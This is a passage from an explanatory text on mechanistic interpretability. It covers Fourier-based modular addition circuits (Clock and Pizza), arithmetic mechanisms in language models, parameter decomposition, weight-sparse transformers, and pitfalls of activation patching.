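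| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. With only one frequency modulo 113, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the model needs several frequencies.

#### Testing the algorithm

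A sum of five such cosines, with only five adjustable numbers, explained 95 percent of the variance in the model's more than 1.4 million output scores. The map from neurons to output scores used ten directions almost exclusively, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85 percent of the neuron's variance, so the parts mostly lined up with the neuron axes.

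Nanda and colleagues then changed the trained model to see which parts it needed.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
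| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

In the last row, the model without those ten directions does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. The improvements in the other rows are tiny in absolute terms because the original loss was already close to zero, but they show that the discarded remainder wasn't contributing anything useful.

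The same frequencies also explain what happened during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the model memorised its training pairs without using the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues had expected memorised answers to be spread over all the frequencies, so that removing the five key ones would hardly affect them. From pass 1,400 to about pass 9,400, removing those five hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, even though accuracy on new pairs had not yet risen. Weight decay then removed the memorised solution. The same training run therefore produced a solution that was disorderly in the Fourier basis and later one that was orderly in it.

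### What later work corrected

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can add on a circle without multiplying cosines. They named the algorithm above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. Their Pizza network, which added modulo 59, had constant attention, so it averaged the points for the two numbers.

On a clock face with 12 numbers, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 6. Both pairs sum to 8, and the midpoint points to half the sum. The pair 10 and 10 also sums to 8 modulo 12, but its midpoint points to 10, the opposite direction from 4. Doubling the angle gives 8 in both cases, because twice 4 is 8 and twice 10 is 20, which is 8 on the clock.

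The method fails for numbers on opposite sides. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre, which has no direction. In general, the score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

so the network is less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network's embeddings to one circle, it answered only 32.8 percent of pairs correctly. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

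With one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the output scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75 percent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found a similar overlap in artificial data, where the Clock's and the Pizza's bases each explained 81 percent of the variance in scores generated purely by the other algorithm. So a good fit to periodic functions is not enough to identify an algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) instead looks for products of a factor that depends on a and one that depends on b, which the sum requires.

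#### Inside the MLP

Neither study explained how the MLP does its part of the computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this for the Pizza. If the midpoint has angle t, four ReLU neurons can compute |cos t| − |sin t|, which is roughly cos(2t). At t = 30 degrees, for example, the neurons give 0.37, while cos(2t) is 0.5. Real networks use many more neurons, each most active for midpoints in a different direction. A neuron with angle φ on the input side writes a wave with angle 2φ on the output side. Adding the neurons' outputs approximates an integral, as adding thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve, and the integral gives exactly the doubled angle.

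Yip and colleagues also proposed a demanding test of understanding. An explanation should let us put a limit on the MLP's errors from its weights alone, with far less work than running it on every possible input, which would describe its behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Their explanation passed this test, and the pattern held in another 150 transformers.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubled angles in a simpler network with 512 neurons that added modulo 23. Each neuron alone predicted the answer poorly, but the angles were evenly spread within each frequency, so the neurons' errors cancelled. The random starting weights determined which frequency each neuron learned.

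#### One algorithm or two?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that Clock and Pizza are two different algorithms. They examined the inputs to the neurons of one frequency in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two directions explained over 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed the flat disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Only networks with separate weights for the two numbers being added had a different arrangement of points, and the disc is a projection of that arrangement.

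An earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), proposes a more general description that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and a handful of frequencies together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies a network learns grows with the logarithm of the modulus if the network has trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. They don't know why simpler networks learn all the frequencies.

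All these corrections kept the single-frequency parts, but several changed the account of how the parts combine. Ablations like those in the table can show that a model depends on certain parts without showing how it uses them.

Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings by their strict criterion, and only 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones did. In some of the others, the embeddings of the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

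### The task supplied the basis

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case. Adding a fixed number shifts every number around the circle by the same amount. Fourier waves are the functions that keep their frequency under such a shift, so someone who knew the mathematics could have guessed the right basis before seeing the weights. The network also had only one task, and researchers could test every possible input.

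A small change to the task can hide the structure in a learned solution. An earlier study of modular multiplication reported that networks used all the frequencies, with no clear sparse structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) interprets the learned solution as a clock if we order the numbers by their discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 6 has logarithm 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the logarithms to get 5, and the fifth power in the list is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A wave that is regular in this order looks irregular when we list the numbers from 1 to 6, so failing to find structure in one basis is only weak evidence that there is none.

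### Arithmetic in language models

Nobody can derive the right basis for ordinary English this way. Arithmetic prompts are a useful intermediate case because the task is simple, but the model learned it along with its other abilities.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that three language models use a version of the Clock. The paper describes a number's representation as a helix, which combines a straight component that grows with the number and circular components that repeat. At some layers, a helix for a + b with only nine parameters fitted the last token's activations better than the 27 directions of greatest variance did. In the model studied in most detail, MLPs 14 to 18 build this helix, and MLPs 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, read the answer from it.

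The quality of the fit is good evidence for the representation but weaker evidence for the Clock algorithm, because the Pizza algorithm also starts from circles and ends with a wave in a + b. To establish that the network uses the Clock, we would need to know how the MLPs combine the two inputs.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", made of neurons that each follow a simple rule. Some rules concern the range of the result and others its digits. The paper classifies one neuron in layer 30 under both kinds, with results from 4 to 6 and the pattern 005. The number tokens it promoted most were "5", "005" and "05", but the next were "948" and "891", which fit neither rule, so even a neat label can miss some of a neuron's effects.

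The two accounts may describe the same computation, with the helix describing the vector in the residual stream and the heuristics describing the neurons that read or write it. A rule such as "the result ends in 5" repeats every 10 numbers, so a neuron could read it from a circle. A rule such as "the result is between 400 and 450" corresponds to a range along the straight component. The two findings are consistent with this explanation, but neither paper establishes it.

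#### Do many small rules count as parts?

Suppose a model has one rule for each last digit of the result and one for each block of ten numbers. For results from 0 to 999, this makes 10 + 100 = 110 rules, and exactly one number satisfies any given last-digit rule together with any given block rule. A person can understand each rule, see how the rules combine and predict what happens if one is missing. The solution can reasonably be said to have understandable parts, even though it isn't the method taught in school.

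Each rule in a table that covers the million pairs of numbers below 1,000 one by one is also easy to understand, but the table is as long as the behaviour it explains. Rules are a useful decomposition if there are far fewer of them than inputs, if the same rules recur on different inputs, and if we know how they combine. Whether a bag of heuristics meets this standard depends on how much of the model's accuracy a short list of rules recovers.

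### Splitting the weights without guessing a basis

Researchers drew on their knowledge of arithmetic to arrive at both the Fourier waves and the helix. Parameter decomposition tries to find a model's parts without such knowledge. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that even reading the raw weights one by one assumes a basis, with one axis for each weight. Its method instead splits the full list of weights into components that sum to the original list.

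Each of those components was as large as the whole network, so the memory cost was high. A thousand components for a model with 67 million weights would require 67 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix separately:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads along a direction v and writes along a direction u, like a term in a singular value decomposition. Unlike in that decomposition, the directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the parts can separate features in superposition. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, describing one part takes 1,536 numbers, while the full matrix has 589,824.

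Any matrix can be split into parts of this form in endless ways, so finding parts that add up to the right weights proves very little. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose method the previous section described, also require that the model still work without the parts that don't matter on a given input. Removing different combinations of those parts catches ones that cancel each other. Suppose three parts contribute 3, 5 and −5 to an output. Removing the last two together leaves the output at 3, so they look unnecessary. But removing only the 5 changes the output to −2, and removing only the −5 changes it to 8. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combinations whose removal does the most damage, whereas the earlier method chose combinations at random.

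On their four-layer language model, this method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders under standard training, with less feature splitting and about equally interpretable parts. They also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts words for emotions. An edit with a predictable effect is good evidence that a part does what its description says, although this was a single proof of concept. The method favours solutions with few active parts, so training partly accounts for the small number of parts, but surviving the worst removals is harder to explain that way. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on models close to the size of current leading ones.

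### Training a model to have fewer connections

Another approach is to train a model to be simple from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

This constraint privileges the native axes even in the residual stream. Suppose a neuron reads the stream with the weights (2, 0). Rotating the stream by 45 degrees would change them to (1.41, 1.41), which has two nonzero weights instead of one. The constraint therefore favors putting a concept on one axis. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that the residual activations became more heavy-tailed as the weights became sparser.

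They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside it was replaced with its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Part of that difference comes from the choice of coordinates. The circuits are made of single neurons and single attention and residual coordinates, and most of these are arbitrary in a dense model, so its circuits would look large even if the computation were simple in another basis.

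The quotation circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits in this much detail, but they chose circuits that seemed simple and spent about a day on each.

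*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and interpreted single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

For a model of fixed size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve both circuit size and prediction quality, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best dense models.

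A sparse model also doesn't explain a dense one that people already use. Gao and colleagues are trying to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations at every layer. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model could reproduce the dense model's outputs through different steps, as replacement models for attention can.

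### Checking the proposed parts

#### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness, the measure used earlier for neuron circuits, shows only whether the proposed parts are enough to produce the behaviour. To test whether the set is complete, meaning that it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, we remove those parts and see whether the behaviour remains. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough to answer correctly. Keeping only the first gives perfect faithfulness, but removing it changes nothing because the second still produces the correct answer. We would miss the second mechanism if we tested only faithfulness.

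The ten directions in the addition model passed both tests. The loss was near zero when Nanda and colleagues kept only those directions and 5.27 when they removed them. The circuits in the sparse models also passed, as removing their few parts from an otherwise intact model severely damaged its performance.

#### New inputs

Predicting a surprising failure is stronger evidence, because the researchers can't have fitted their explanation to that failure. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits detects whether a list in Python code is nested inside another list. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough.

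Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly treats it as nested. If a nested list with two opening brackets is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05 and the model would wrongly treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit, and the full model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a similar method.

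#### Random controls

Proposed parts also need to be compared with random models and random directions, as described earlier. For modular addition, "Grokking Can Be Steered" kept or removed frequencies in order of their strength, then repeated the test with 20 random selections of the same size. If the random selections had done as well, there would have been no more reason to treat the strong frequencies as the model's parts than any other frequencies.

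#### When a successful edit is misleading

Researchers often test a direction by patching it. They run the model on one input but replace the activation along that direction with its value from another input. If the output changes as expected, the direction seems to carry the information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong.

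The smallest example copies a number x through three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x) and output weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first has no effect because its weight is 0, and the second would affect the output if it were active, but it is always zero.

Now suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds fully even though neither unit normally contributes to the output. The first unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output.

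Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small when it had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used training to find a direction that seemed to record which name came first. They checked a direction in an MLP by removing the component that the output matrix maps to zero and patching again. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name and how often it changed the answer.

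| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored component | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that normally can't affect the output, while the residual direction's effect hardly depended on such a component. MLPs are especially prone to this problem because GPT-2's MLP output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 coordinates, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the matrix's output.

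Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a genuine direction can fail this check too. In the three-unit example, removing the ignored component from the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives 1.8 instead of 5. The misleading direction gives 2.6, so it does better than the genuine one. If we first rescale what remains to length 1, both give 5. Neither version of the check picks out the genuine direction, because this network has only one output, and removing everything that output ignores leaves only one direction. GPT-2's output matrix leaves 768 dimensions, so the check can be informative there.

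Wu and colleagues also consider changing 4.2 percent of answers too weak an effect to count as a finding, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several model components usually share such a signal, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is significant. The weak result makes this MLP direction a poor example of a convincing illusion, but a patch that works mainly through an ignored component is still poor evidence of what the model normally does.

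The disagreement is partly about coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of their small network can make the misleading direction play the role of the genuine one. That layer is linear, so its three units are not a preferred set of coordinates. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model, which the architecture keeps separate. It is sensible to patch the whole component as well. If that has no effect, as with the MLP in layer 8, a large effect from one direction inside it needs another explanation.

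### What would count against understandable parts

The clearest evidence that a learned solution doesn't break into understandable parts would be an explanation that keeps growing as it covers more inputs. If a network memorised a random answer for each of the 12,769 pairs, recording its table of answers would take about 6.8 bits per pair, or about 87,000 bits in total, and no change of basis could shorten it. For a language model, we could measure how many parts are needed to explain one task, then ten, then a hundred. If nearly every new task required new parts and few parts recurred, the model would resemble the table more than it resembles the addition network.

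Strong interactions between parts would also be evidence that the solution doesn't break into separate parts. We can describe a part on its own only if removing it has a similar effect regardless of which other parts are running, or if we can state briefly how the effect changes. With 20 parts, there are more than a million combinations to remove. If the results followed no simple rule, we would learn little about the model by studying each part separately.

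A failed search is harder to interpret, as with modular multiplication, because the researchers may have used the wrong basis or a weak method. Researchers can test the method on a network of similar size with a known solution, after scrambling its coordinates at random. If the method recovers the known parts there but finds none in the model of interest, a disordered solution becomes the more likely explanation.
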